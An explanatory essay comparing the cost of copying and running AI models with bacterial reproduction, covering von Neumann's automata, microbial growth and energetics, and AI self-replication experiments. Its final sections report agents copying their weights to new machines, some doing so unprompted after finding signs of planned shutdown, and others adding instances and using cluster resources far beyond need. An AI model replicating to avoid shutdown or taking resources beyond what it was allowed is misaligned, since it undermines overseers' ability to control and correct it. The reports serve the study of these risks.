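# How compute and hardware costs make AI copying unlike biological reproduction

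## What copying means for a cell and for an AI model

To reproduce, a bacterium takes in sugar, salts and a few other simple substances, builds a second set of everything it contains, and splits in two. This takes no intelligence, yet bacteria live almost everywhere on Earth, because each of the two cells can do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that the ability to reproduce alone explained why there are so many organisms. His *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, argues that anything as complicated as an organism should hardly ever occur by chance. But if one ever does, and it can reproduce, there will soon be many, "at least if the milieu is reasonable".

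Copying an AI model's file is different from running the model. A computer can copy the file in minutes, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) correctly describes this copying as cheap and exact. The paper also notes that current models are so expensive to store and run that one spreading in secret would be easy to detect. Easy reproduction let microbes spread across the planet without any intelligence, but this doesn't imply that an intelligent AI model would spread even faster, because its copies must also be stored and run.

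### Weights, tokens and FLOP

The models discussed here are mostly language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model consists of its weights, a list of anywhere from hundreds of millions to a trillion or more numbers. Its input is text split into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A fixed series of multiplications and additions combines the weights with the tokens so far to produce a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Running a finished model this way is called inference. Training is the earlier process that sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well.

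Engineers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token. Hintze applies this rule to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest language models in general use, which has 0.6 billion weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The total is about 10²³ FLOP, far more than a university research group can afford. At two bytes per weight, the finished file takes up a little over a gigabyte and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who copies it gets the result of the training without paying for it, and to that extent the claim that AI is cheap to copy is correct.

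### Three acts under one name

"Copying an AI" can mean duplicating the weights, starting another instance, or building the hardware that an instance runs on.

Duplicating the weights produces a weight copy, and a weight copy does nothing. It stays on a disk, inert, until a machine loads it.

An instance is one running stream of a model's work, with its own context (the tokens available to the model as it works). It needs chip memory to hold the weights and the context, a share of the chip's time, and electricity for as long as it runs. It may not need its own copy of the weights, since many instances can share one copy already loaded on a set of chips. A company that serves a million conversations at once does not keep a separate copy for each.

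Chip factories, construction crews and power companies provide the hardware that AI models run on. Copying a model's file or starting an instance doesn't produce any new chips.

Copying an AI model's weights and running the model are separate acts. Somebody could store a thousand copies of the weights without running any of them, or run a thousand instances from a single stored copy. When a cell divides, one continuous process of growth produces the second copy of its DNA, the second set of machinery and the second body. Adding one more bacterium therefore always means growing another whole cell, with the resources that takes. Adding "one more AI" can mean several things, including storing another copy or running another instance, and their costs differ enormously.

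### A description used twice

Von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Ordinary manufacturing suggests that it can't, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. He gave his answer in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and developed it further in the lectures and manuscripts that Burks published.

An imaginary machine with three units sits in a reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts float about. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and assembles that machine from the floating parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it. The control unit, C, switches the other two on in turn. φ(X) denotes the description of a machine X. When the three-unit machine receives φ(X), C first has B duplicate the description, then has A build X, which uses up one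 duplicate. C then attaches another duplicate to X and releases the pair, X + φ(X).

So far this is only a very flexible factory. But X can be any machine, and in particular it can be A + B + C:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C).

None of the units reproduces itself alone, but together they produce an offspring that has everything it needs to reproduce in turn. Burks adds that B has to make three copies of the description, since A destroys the one it reads: one for A to use up, one for the offspring, and one for the parent, which could not otherwise reproduce a second time.

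The scheme works because the description is used in two ways: the constructor, A, interprets it as instructions, and the copier, B, duplicates it without interpreting it. Otherwise, a complete description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) presents this dual use as von Neumann's way of avoiding the infinite regress.

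Von Neumann proposed all this before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and he compared the description to a gene and the copier's work to the duplication of genetic material. Lano (2023), in *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine*, states that living organisms implement the scheme. In a bacterium, certain enzymes copy the DNA. Ribosomes, which assemble amino acids into proteins, do much of the constructor's work, and they also make the proteins of new ribosomes. This last fact matters most because, by von Neumann's standard, as *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) reports it, a self-replicating factory is non-trivial only if its constructor can build every machine in the factory, including itself, given the raw materials. This condition distinguishes a cell from a growing crystal, which also makes more of itself.

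An AI model fits half of the scheme, in that its weights are a description and any computer's ordinary file-copying function is the copier. It doesn't fit the other half, because a cell's machinery reads genes and makes, among other things, more of that machinery, while a chip running the weights produces tokens. Those tokens may be valuable, and may even be code for training the next model, which Hintze counts as a first step towards language models producing their own components, but they are not chips. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who insisted that the genetic script contains a description of the machinery that carries it out, not the machinery itself. The gap is wider for AI, because DNA describes the ribosome but a model's weights do not specify the chip that runs them.

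*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) turns this difference into a test for objects in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by fixed rules. Von Neumann built his most detailed model in such a grid. An object counts as a self-reproducer if its copies multiply and it passes some further checks. It must divide into a code, whose changes pass to the offspring, and a machine, whose changes do not, because the offspring's machine is built afresh from the code. The machine must be decodable from the code, and removing the machine must stop the copying. Doubrovinski proves that the test excludes trivial cases, such as a grid where every "on" cell switches on its neighbours. The proof that it includes von Neumann's own machine still depends on unproved hypotheses.

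A bacterium's DNA acts, at least informally, as a code for building the cell. Descendants inherit a mutation in the DNA but not a damaged ribosome, and the DNA stays inert without the cell's machinery. A model's weights resemble a code in that every later copy of the file includes any change to a weight, but nobody could decode a server from them. Usually an engineer or a program copies the file, so switching the model off does not affect the copying. Doubrovinski makes a similar point about von Neumann's copier B, which copies any description it receives, so the copying is B's doing and not the description's. But if the model runs as an agent with access to the file system and issues the command to copy its own weights, switching it off does stop the copying. Such a model is a replicator in the broad sense, because it brings about copies of itself, however much help it needs from its surroundings,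 but it still does not construct the machine it runs on.

### A bacterium, a virus and a model

Biology has its own examples of replicators that build very little. A virus particle is a stretch of genetic material in a protein coat, and outside a cell it does nothing, much like a weight copy on a disk. The host cell, in Hintze's summary, provides the building blocks and also the entire metabolism and replication machinery. (That is slightly too strong. Some viruses have a gene for their own copying enzyme, but the host's ribosomes have to make the enzyme.)

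| | Bacterium | Virus | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Its DNA | Its DNA or RNA | Its weights |
| What copies the description | Its own enzymes | The host's enzymes, or its own after the host has made them | Any computer with room for the file |
| What reads the description | Its own ribosomes and enzymes | The host's ribosomes | Chips |
| Where that reading machinery comes from | The bacterium makes it | The host makes it | Chip factories make it |
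| Source of usable energy | Its own breakdown of nutrients | The host's metabolism | The power grid |
| What must exist before one more copy can work | Simple nutrients in a tolerable place | A living cell of the right kind | A powered computer with enough free memory |

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes "simple reproducers" from "scaffolded reproducers", and the essay *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* takes up his terms. A simple reproducer can reproduce using its own resources and is not made of smaller things that can do the same. The standard example is a bacterium. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, depends on elaborate machinery outside itself. Under this classification, an AI model is a scaffolded reproducer.

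The comparison to a virus also has limits, some of which make copying harder for an AI model and some easier. A virus's hosts reproduce on their own, which renews its supply of machinery, while data centers multiply only when people decide to pay for them. But many viruses destroy the cells they use, whereas an AI instance that stops leaves its chips intact, so the next instance can start on them at once.

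### No organism is self-sufficient either

The contrast between AI copying and biological reproduction is easy to overstate. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that reproduction looks trivial now that everyone copies files, and it emphasizes the word "self", meaning that a system must copy itself independently of anything else. No living thing meets that standard if it is taken literally. Hintze makes this point against those who would disqualify language models for relying on machines they do not build. Every known organism needs building blocks, energy, space and suitable physical conditions. Humans are still considered able to reproduce, even though they need a mate and a diet containing the amino acids their bodies cannot make.

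Von Neumann met a version of this worry in 1955, when the geneticist Joshua Lederberg sent him part of a draft. It suggested that the organized parts in von Neumann's model already contained information and so perhaps begged the question of biological reproduction. Von Neumann (1955) disagreed, replying that the medium stays the same whatever is built in it, so the information about a particular machine must be in the machine that builds it, not in the medium. Lederberg (1955) answered that any working model would in practice have a good deal of information in its parts, but added that this is "no different from any organism", whose self-sufficiency is also limited.

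Von Neumann's argument applies fairly well to AI. The same server can run many different models, so whatever distinguishes one model from another must be in the weights. But the argument covers only information, not where the physical medium comes from. Von Neumann wanted to know whether self-reproduction is logically possible, so he could assume an unlimited supply of parts and leave the problem of fuel and energy for later. An estimate of how fast AI can spread has to account for both parts and energy.

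So Hintze's objection succeeds against a demand for total independence, but a difference of degree remains in how much ready-made machinery must already exist before one more copy can work. Von Neumann warns that choosing elementary parts that are too large and complex defines the problem away. If a finished server counts as a part, then an AI model reproduces very well. Doubrovinski mentions a definition from soft-matter physics on which an object reproduces itself if its copies grow exponentially while its building blocks are in excess. Weights surrounded by idle servers would meet this definition, as does a bacterium with sugar and salts as its building blocks. But a server is among the most elaborate objects that people manufacture, so one cannot just assume an excess of them.

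### Cost and ceiling

The comparison now comes down to two measurable quantities. The first is the resources needed for one more copy. A bacterium uses energy and material to make a second cell, while another instance of an AI model takes up memory, chip time and electricity. The second is the maximum number of copies and how fast that maximum rises.

A population that starts at N₀ with a doubling time of T grows to N₀ × 2^(t/T) after time t, until it reaches the limit its surroundings can support. For bacteria in a flask, sugar usually sets that limit. For AI, the limit at any moment is roughly H/h, where H is the hardware available and h is the hardware one instance occupies.

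In an invented example, a company has hardware for 10,000 instances and starts with one. If the number of instances doubles every hour, they fill the hardware in about 13 hours; if it doubles every minute, they fill it in about 13 minutes. After that, the number can grow only if the total hardware (H) grows or the hardware each instance needs (h) shrinks. If the hardware doubles in a year and better software halves what each instance needs, the company will have room for 40,000 instances at the end of the year, however quickly it can copy a file. A bacterium with food around it builds the machinery for the next generation as it grows, so its doubling time includes the time this takes. The corresponding figure for AI is the doubling time of H/h, the number of instances the hardware can run.

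## Measurements of what a microbe spends to reproduce

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can double in about 20 minutes, and the salt marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can do so in less than ten. Thiele, Gutschmann and colleagues (2021) call *V. natriegens* the fastest-growing non-pathogenic bacterium yet reported in *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. Both species grow this fast only for short periods in warm, well-aired broth full of ready-made nutrients.

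### How fast bacteria double

While food is plentiful, a culture that starts with N₀ cells has N₀ × e^(μt) cells after t hours, where μ is the growth rate per hour. The doubling time is ln 2 / μ, or about 0.69/μ. To find μ, experimenters measure something proportional to the number of cells, usually the cloudiness of the liquid or the rate at which it takes up oxygen. They plot the natural logarithm of the readings against time, and the slope of the straight part is μ.

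The measured growth rate depends partly on which part of the growth curve researchers choose. Forsten, Gerdes and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, took an oxygen reading every 15 minutes and ignored the first half hour, when temperature could distort the result. They then fitted a line to every run of five readings and kept the steepest one that fitted well, so their maximum growth rate describes a culture's fastest hour of growth. For *V. natriegens* on rich medium, they cite a doubling time of 9.8 minutes, while Thiele and colleagues cite 9.4. They add that other laboratories have reported times under ten minutes only for short periods.

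Rich medium contains amino acids and other parts that a cell can use directly. Minimal medium contains one sugar and some salts, so the cell has to make all its amino acids itself and grows more slowly. Forsten and colleagues reached a top growth rate of 1.97 per hour for *V. natriegens* on glucose and minerals, which is a doubling time of 21 minutes and the highest rate yet reported for the species on such a medium. Thiele and colleagues got 1.36 per hour, or 31 minutes.

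*E. coli* slows down in the same way. A review by Brückner, Scherer and colleagues (2026), *Is faster always better?*, reports a growth rate of up to 2 per hour on rich medium, a doubling time of about 20 minutes, and 0.76 per hour for a common laboratory strain on glucose, a doubling time of 55 minutes. Strains also differ, and one called Turbo takes 27 minutes to double even on rich medium.

### The energy in one new cell

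Building an *E. coli* cell takes a minimum of about 9.54 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, according to *The minimum energy required to build a cell* (Ortega-Arzola, Higgins and Cockell, 2024). The figure comes from a program that uses an organism's DNA and protein sequences to add up the free energy (energy available to do work) needed to join small building blocks into large molecules. The minimum for a gram of dry *E. coli* is 331 joules, roughly enough to heat a gram of water from room temperature almost to boiling. The minimums per gram for yeast, mammalian cells and a synthetic cell with a stripped-down genome are all within about 7 percent of that.

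Proteins account for 61 percent of the energy total for *E. coli*, membrane lipids for 22 percent, and the genome for about 1 percent. In von Neumann's terms, nearly all of the energy goes into building the machine rather than duplicating its description.

The calculation gives a minimum because it starts from ready-made building blocks, leaves out upkeep and assumes no waste. The estimate for carbohydrates is weaker: data on them are scarce, so Ortega-Arzola and colleagues used the average energy requirement of the other components.

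A living cell powers its chemistry with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when water splits it. The cell regenerates ATP using energy from food. Ortega-Arzola and colleagues assume that ATP releases 35 kilojoules per mole, so their minimum corresponds to about 1.6 billion ATP molecules. Biologists disagree sharply about how many a real *E. coli* needs.

The low figure is based on a 1973 calculation by the microbiologist Stouthamer, who worked through the known chemical pathways from glucose and salts to each component of the cell. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, converts Stouthamer's result to 5.8 billion ATP per division, including the ATP used to import nutrients. Linking amino acids into proteins uses more than half of this total, at 4 ATP per link. Making the amino acids uses only 0.28 ATP each on average, because the pathways to several of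 them also produce ATP.

Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, give a much higher figure. They compared how fast cells consumed food with how fast they divided, in species whose cell volumes span four orders of magnitude, and converted the food to ATP. Growth took about 27 billion ATP per cubic micrometre of cell, and one *E. coli* is about that size. Upkeep added only 0.39 billion an hour, which is trivial for a cell that divides every 20 minutes. They estimated that an amino acid takes about 30 ATP to make, a hundred times Stouthamer's average. Martin applied per-molecule figures of this kind to a whole *E. coli* and got about 40 billion ATP, or 44 billion with upkeep.

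Most of the gap comes from the decision to count energy a cell forgoes as well as energy it uses. A cell that turns sugar into an amino acid can no longer burn that sugar for energy. Lynch and Marinov add the ATP it could have gained to the ATP it actually used. They state this openly and also report a direct cost, which leaves out the forgone ATP. For a typical bacterial membrane lipid, the total is roughly 320 ATP and the direct cost is roughly 110.

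Lynch, an evolutionary biologist, defends the larger sum as a way to answer an evolutionary question. A cell with an extra feature has fewer resources left for growth, whether it burned them or built them into the feature. In his response, which Martin quotes, Lynch divides the cost of such an "embellishment" by the total cost of the cell to estimate how much the feature affects the time the cell takes to divide. He adds that other scientists count costs this way. *Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter on the method, defends ATP as the common unit on the grounds that the number of ATP molecules needed to build an offspring cell stays fairly constant from one food to another, while the yield per unit of carbon can vary a lot.

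Martin (2025) had already accepted, in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, that counting forgone ATP can work for a small extra burden, such as a plasmid (a loop of DNA separate from the main chromosome). The method's inventors designed it for such burdens. But he denies that anyone can add up forgone ATP over a whole cell. His analogy is that a piece of wood can heat an oven or mend a chair, but nobody can build a house from the ashes.

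In his 2026 reply to Lynch, he also checks whether glucose could supply 44 billion ATP per cell. Cultures grown on glucose typically yield about 16 grams of dry cells per mole of ATP, or 10.5 billion ATP per cell. To make 44 billion from the same amount of glucose, *E. coli* would need about 120 ATP from each glucose molecule, but it can get at most about 30.

| Estimate for one *E. coli* cell | What it counts | ATP (billions) | Energy (billionths of a joule) |
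|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega-Arzola and colleagues | Joining ready-made building blocks, with no waste | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Stouthamer, converted by Martin | ATP used to build the cell from glucose and salts | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Growth yields, converted by Martin | ATP the cell makes from its food | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| Lynch and Marinov | Food consumed for growth, converted to ATP | 27 | 1.6 |
| Lynch's costs per molecule, summed by Martin | ATP used, ATP forgone and upkeep | 44 | 2.6 |

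Martin has the better argument about how much energy a cell actually uses, since a cell cannot use ATP it never made. But his supply figure combines measured growth and food consumption with an estimate of how much ATP the cell's enzymes get from that food. Either way, a cell needs very little energy to reproduce. Even on the highest estimate in the table, one joule would be enough to produce nearly 400 million cells.

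### How close a cell comes to the physical limit

The physicist Jeremy England asked what the laws of thermodynamics alone require of anything that copies itself. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derives a lower bound on the heat it must release, which one can write as

Q ≥ kT × [ln(g/δ) − Δs].

Q is the average heat released in making one copy. kT is the temperature expressed as an energy, about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at the temperature where *E. coli* grows best. The growth rate g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy falls apart into exactly the ingredients it came from. Δs is the change in internal entropy, roughly the disorder of the cells and the medium together, expressed as a number without units.

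The motions of individual molecules can run in either direction, so a process that almost never runs backwards must have released enough heat, or created enough disorder, to make the reverse that improbable. This minimum is higher for a replicator that multiplies quickly (high g) and makes long-lasting copies (low δ).

Nobody has seen a bacterium revert to the nutrients it grew from, so England had to estimate how unlikely that is. In the preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he considers only the roughly 1.6 billion peptide bonds that hold an *E. coli* cell's proteins together. Each would last about 600 years if left alone, and he estimates how likely they all are to break within one 20-minute division. From this he calculates the minimum heat a division must release. He compares it with heat measurements from 1961, which come to 220 kT per peptide bond, or about 1.5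 billionths of a joule per division, and concludes that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum. The ratio is higher in the published paper, and MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow?* reports it as at most about six.

England also applied the bound to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour. RNA lasts about four years before it breaks down, so the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so the same reaction with DNA would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole. That is more than it has available, so it could not run at that speed.

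Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the physics behind the bound but rejects the usual reading of it. England's derivation covers the step from one replicator to two. Kolchinsky extends it to the step from n replicators to n + 1 and gets

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n,

where σ is the entropy produced in making one replicator. The value of σ is fixed by the kind of replicator, but ln n grows without limit as the population grows, so no finite σ can satisfy the inequality for every n. Something in the assumptions has to go. Kolchinsky concludes that no replicator can both multiply at a constant rate per individual and revert to its ingredients at a constant rate per individual.

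A bacterium dies by breaking down into waste, which is a different process from growth in reverse. No universal law connects the rates of these two processes, so biologists cannot use England's bound to calculate how much heat a given growth rate and death rate require. For *E. coli*, the bound still allows a rough comparison between a measured amount of heat and an estimate of how improbable the reverse of one division is.

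The heat measurement also provides a check on the disputed ATP figures. Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,872 kilojoules, by Martin's figures, and nearly all the energy in the sugar a cell burns must end up as heat, since the new cell stores very little. At 30 ATP per glucose, making 10.5 billion ATP would release about 1.7 billionths of a joule, close to the measured 1.5. Making 44 billion would release about 7 billionths. The check is crude because the heat figure comes from cells in rich broth, which need to make fewer of their own parts, but it suggests that *E. coli* uses roughly 10 billion ATP per division. It doesn't apply to Lynch's evolutionary accounting, because the forgone ATP he counts would produce no heat.

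### Why another copy is nearly free

Bacteria can multiply as they do because they need little energy and also make their own parts. *E. coli* makes its own ribosomes, membrane and enzymes from simple nutrients. If it depended on an outside supply of ribosomes, that supply would limit how fast it could reproduce. Apart from oxygen, *V. natriegens* got all its nutrients from the medium Thiele and colleagues used, which contained glucose, table salt, ammonium, phosphate, sulphate, potassium, magnesium and traces of a few other metals.

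Brückner and colleagues report that an *E. coli* cell growing at a rate of 2 per hour contains about 70,000 ribosomes. To keep up that rate, the cell has to add about 40 ribosomes every second, along with everything else it contains. *V. natriegens* growing at 4 per hour has 115,000 ribosomes and has to add nearly 130 a second.

Each new cell then does the same. Suppose instead that the daughters of an *E. coli* cell worked normally but could not reproduce. One cell that produced a daughter every 20 minutes would leave 31 cells after ten hours, counting itself. With fertile daughters, the population doubles 30 times in ten hours, reaching about a billion cells. Each copy takes the same resources and time in both cases, but in the second, every copy adds to the capacity for making more.

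A microbe's reproduction is "nearly free" in the sense that it needs only cheap, simple inputs and each new cell comes with its own productive machinery. A microbe can copy itself within 20 minutes, whereas AI hardware takes at least months to double.

### What unchecked growth would do

Suppose a cell weighing one picogram, a trillionth of a gram, and all its descendants doubled every 20 minutes without limit. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, or 6 × 10³⁹ picograms. Since 2¹³² is about 5.4 × 10³⁹, the lineage would match the Earth's mass after about 132 doublings, which take 44 hours. *V. natriegens*, which doubles in 9.4 minutes, would need less than 21 hours. Martin says that microbiologists learn a version of this calculation in college. He also cites an estimate that some 10⁴⁰ bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled microbes) have ever lived, over about four billion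 years. The lineage would reach that number one doubling after it matched the Earth's mass.

It runs out of food long before then. The growth rate depends on the scarcest thing a cell needs, and microbiologists usually describe this with an equation that Jacques Monod proposed in the 1940s:

μ = μ_max × S / (K + S).

Here S is the concentration of the limiting nutrient, μ_max is the growth rate when that nutrient is plentiful, and K is the concentration at which the growth rate is half of μ_max. When S is far above K, adding more of the nutrient makes no difference. When S is far below K, the growth rate is proportional to S, and adding other nutrients does not help. For example, a cell with plenty of sugar but no phosphorus cannot make DNA.

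The food supply also limits how many cells a population can produce. Thiele and colleagues grew *V. natriegens* in one-litre tanks with 10 grams of glucose per litre, which the bacteria used up in about four hours. At 37 °C, each gram of glucose yielded 0.36 grams of dry cells. Twice the glucose would have yielded twice the cells, but at the measured growth rate it would have lasted only one more doubling, or 31 minutes. A population that grows exponentially uses up even a very large supply almost as quickly as a small one.

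After the glucose ran out, the researchers pumped in more, and supplying enough oxygen became difficult. The control system sped up the stirrers, then raised the air flow, and finally added pure oxygen to the air. Even so, the researchers had to hold growth well below its maximum by limiting the glucose. The cultures at 30 °C reached 55 grams of dry cells per litre after 12 hours, while those at 37 °C had started to shrink. So even with a constant supply of glucose, an engineered tank could not sustain growth near the headline doubling time for half a day.

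Most microbes live on far less energy than *E. coli* in rich broth. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* distinguishes growth limited by the speed of the cell's own chemistry, as in *E. coli* in broth, from growth limited by how fast the cell can extract energy from its surroundings. Archaea that live by oxidizing ammonia, common in seawater and soil, take from a day to several months to double. Bacteria in the crust beneath the deep sea, which get their energy from minerals, take years by current estimates, at least tens of thousands of times as long as *E. coli* in broth.

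A microbial lineage that doubled only once a year would match the Earth's mass in 132 years, and microbes have existed for billions of years, so slow growth alone would not keep their numbers down. Over any long period, microbes must therefore die about as fast as they divide. Viruses and grazing predators kill many of them, and others starve. The supply of energy and nutrients determines how large a population can persist, while the maximum growth rate mostly determines how quickly it recovers after a loss or fills a new space.

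In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) estimated the mass of carbon in every major group of living things. They put the total at about 550 billion tonnes, with about 450 billion in plants and about 70 billion in bacteria, most of which live deep underground. Humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes, so bacteria outweigh people by more than a thousand to one.

Carbon makes up about half of a cell's dry mass. Based on that fraction, an *E. coli* lineage doubling every 20 minutes would match the mass of all the bacteria on Earth after about 99 doublings, or 33 hours. The estimate for all bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, because few boreholes reach the places where most of them live, but an error that large would change the time by only a little over an hour.

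## Experiments in copying an AI model

Some language models that anyone can download have about a trillion weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at that size. At four bits per weight, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which a link carrying 10 gigabits a second can transfer in just under seven minutes.

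*E. coli*'s genome has about 4.6 million base pairs. Each holds two bits, because there are four possibilities, so the whole genome is about 1.2 megabytes. The model's file is over 400,000 times as large, yet it copies in a third of the time the bacterium takes to divide.

If every machine that had the file kept sending it to new machines at that speed, the number of copies would double every 400 seconds, reaching a thousand in a little over an hour and a million in a little over two hours. A million copies would fill half a million terabytes of disk, and none of them would be running. Loading one copy takes 500 gigabytes of chip memory, which requires at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each.

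### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Hintze compares five ways a language model could reproduce, which differ in what the parent passes on, how variation arises and the resources a copy requires. He tested three of them and relied on other researchers' work for a fourth, exact file copying. He discussed the fifth, copying a model and then training the copy further, but did not test it.

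| What the parent passes on | How copies come to differ | Cost of one copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact weights | They don't | A file copy | Reproduces but cannot evolve |
| A program that trains a new model | Errors in writing out the program | Training a small model | Reproduces, and selection improves the copying |
| Its weights, with random changes | A program that the model writes alters some weights | A file copy | Populations died out, stopped changing, or improved a little and stalled |
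| A program and part of its knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Billions of tokens and days of chip time | Passes on the program almost exactly, but only part of the knowledge |
| Its weights and a text for further training | Changes to the text | One round of further training | Hintze did not test this |

Hintze used tiny networks to test whether a model could pass on a program. The first had about 1.2 million weights and had memorized a single text, a program of 1,791 bytes. Running the program builds a new network and trains it to output the same program, so the text is both the instructions and the thing to be copied, as in von Neumann's scheme. Errors in the output are mutations. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and sampled 20 offspring programs in each. In every generation, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked.

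Some large models can write a self-reproducing program from a description of what it has to do. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze tried wrote one whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 models he ran locally did.

Hintze also tested models that wrote a program to copy their own weights with small random changes. Most of the changes that had any effect damaged the copying program. In twelve populations, random changes then disabled the line of the program that introduced them. Parents that copied themselves exactly had no broken offspring, so they took over, and these populations ended up with ordinary file copying.

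Exact copying produces no variation for natural selection to act on, so a model that reproduces this way doesn't evolve. This doesn't slow its growth, because the millionth copy of a file is as capable as the first, and developers can improve a model by training it further without waiting for a useful mutation.

### Training a copy from scratch

In Hintze's teaching experiment, the parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the small model whose original training took about 10²³ FLOP. The parent no longer had access to its training text, so it generated new text to train a child of the same design. The child began with random weights, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to its parent's. The child also trained periodically on the program that ran the whole process, so that it could produce the next generation.

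After 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests. If a parent scored 65 percent on a test where guessing scores 25, a child that recovered a third of the margin would score about 38. Generating the text and training the child took about two days on an H200, a data-center chip that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long, and about three days on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

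By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, training a child on 2 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the work of generating the text. The original training took about 18,000 times as much, because it used 18,000 times as many tokens. Training the child still takes far more compute than copying the file. The 1.2 gigabytes of Qwen3-0.6B would cross the 10-gigabit link in about a second, and the copy would be exact.

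Additional text helps less and less. Hintze's best-fitting curve for the tests levels off at 41 percent of the parent's margin. A straight line fits his results about as well, so it isn't clear that there is a ceiling below the parent's level. He also projects that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows. That is well above 41 percent, so he is presumably using another of his measures, such as answers to factual questions.

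Each of these larger children would take 10 to 16 days to produce on one RTX 5090. At 16 days each, a hundred of them would take about four and a half years on one card, or about 16 days on a hundred cards.

The child model agreed less with its parent as the text became less like the parent's own output. Hintze expects further losses in every generation but measured only one generation, although a child did write a working program that trained a grandchild. A model that could access its own weights would not have to accept such losses.

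### Setting up a running copy

An agent is a language model combined with a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. An agent that can reach the file holding its weights may be able to copy it to another machine and run it there. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 32 agents, each built on a different model, and allowed each agent ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if both the model and the agent program were running on the target machine and answered a greeting.

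Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves at least once. The two best, built on models with 123 billion and 33 billion weights, succeeded in seven attempts out of ten. A model with about 15 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to do better. None of the models was newer than January 2025. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent copied itself without being told to, after finding signs that people planned to shut it down.

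These results seem to conflict with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that their models could complete only a few of the steps needed for replication. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities, but they couldn't check because the companies had not described their agent programs in enough detail. The companies' tests also included different tasks, such as installing a small open model, while Pan and colleagues required each agent to copy its own weights and program. But their first step, "resource acquisition", only required logging in to a local service with credentials from the task description, whereas an agent that had to rent a machine would also need money and an account.

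*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of the report by Liu and colleagues, describes a test in which agents ran a service on a cluster (a group of machines under common management) and had to keep up with demand. Nobody asked the agents to copy themselves. The 2025 edition contrasts this with earlier work that mainly examined whether agents could replicate, including RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute. Liu and colleagues report that larger models within a family showed more risk of self-replication, but that ability alone did not determine the outcome. Some highly capable models kept within limits, while others of comparable ability kept adding instances without restraint.

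For the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues made the task harder. An automated process kept shutting down instances of the agent's service, and the agent had to keep the service available. Adding instances to the same deployment helped only briefly, because the process removed them too. A lasting solution required creating a separate deployment.

Of the 21 model variants in this test, 18 started at least one new instance in some trials, and six of them did so in every trial. Only seven ever set up a working separate deployment. The most successful, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 percent of trials. Several models used far more of the cluster than they needed, and Claude Sonnet 4 ran more than three instances in 90 percent of trials. All these models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

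Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so a new instance of Claude in the Shanghai laboratory's cluster must have been a copy of only the agent program, which sent its requests to a model on somebody else's servers. The agent with the highest success rate in the study therefore never copied its weights. Pan and colleagues chose open models to avoid this problem. If a company turned off the server that ran a closed model, the original agent and its copy would both stop.

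In all these tests, the researchers supplied the hardware, and none of the agents had to pay for chips or electricity. Pan and colleagues used one server with eight A800 chips, seven for the original agent and one for the copy. The "second machine" was a separate section of the same server. The agents in Shanghai worked on a cluster that was already running, and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a similar set-up, with tasks such as balancing the load across a managed cluster.

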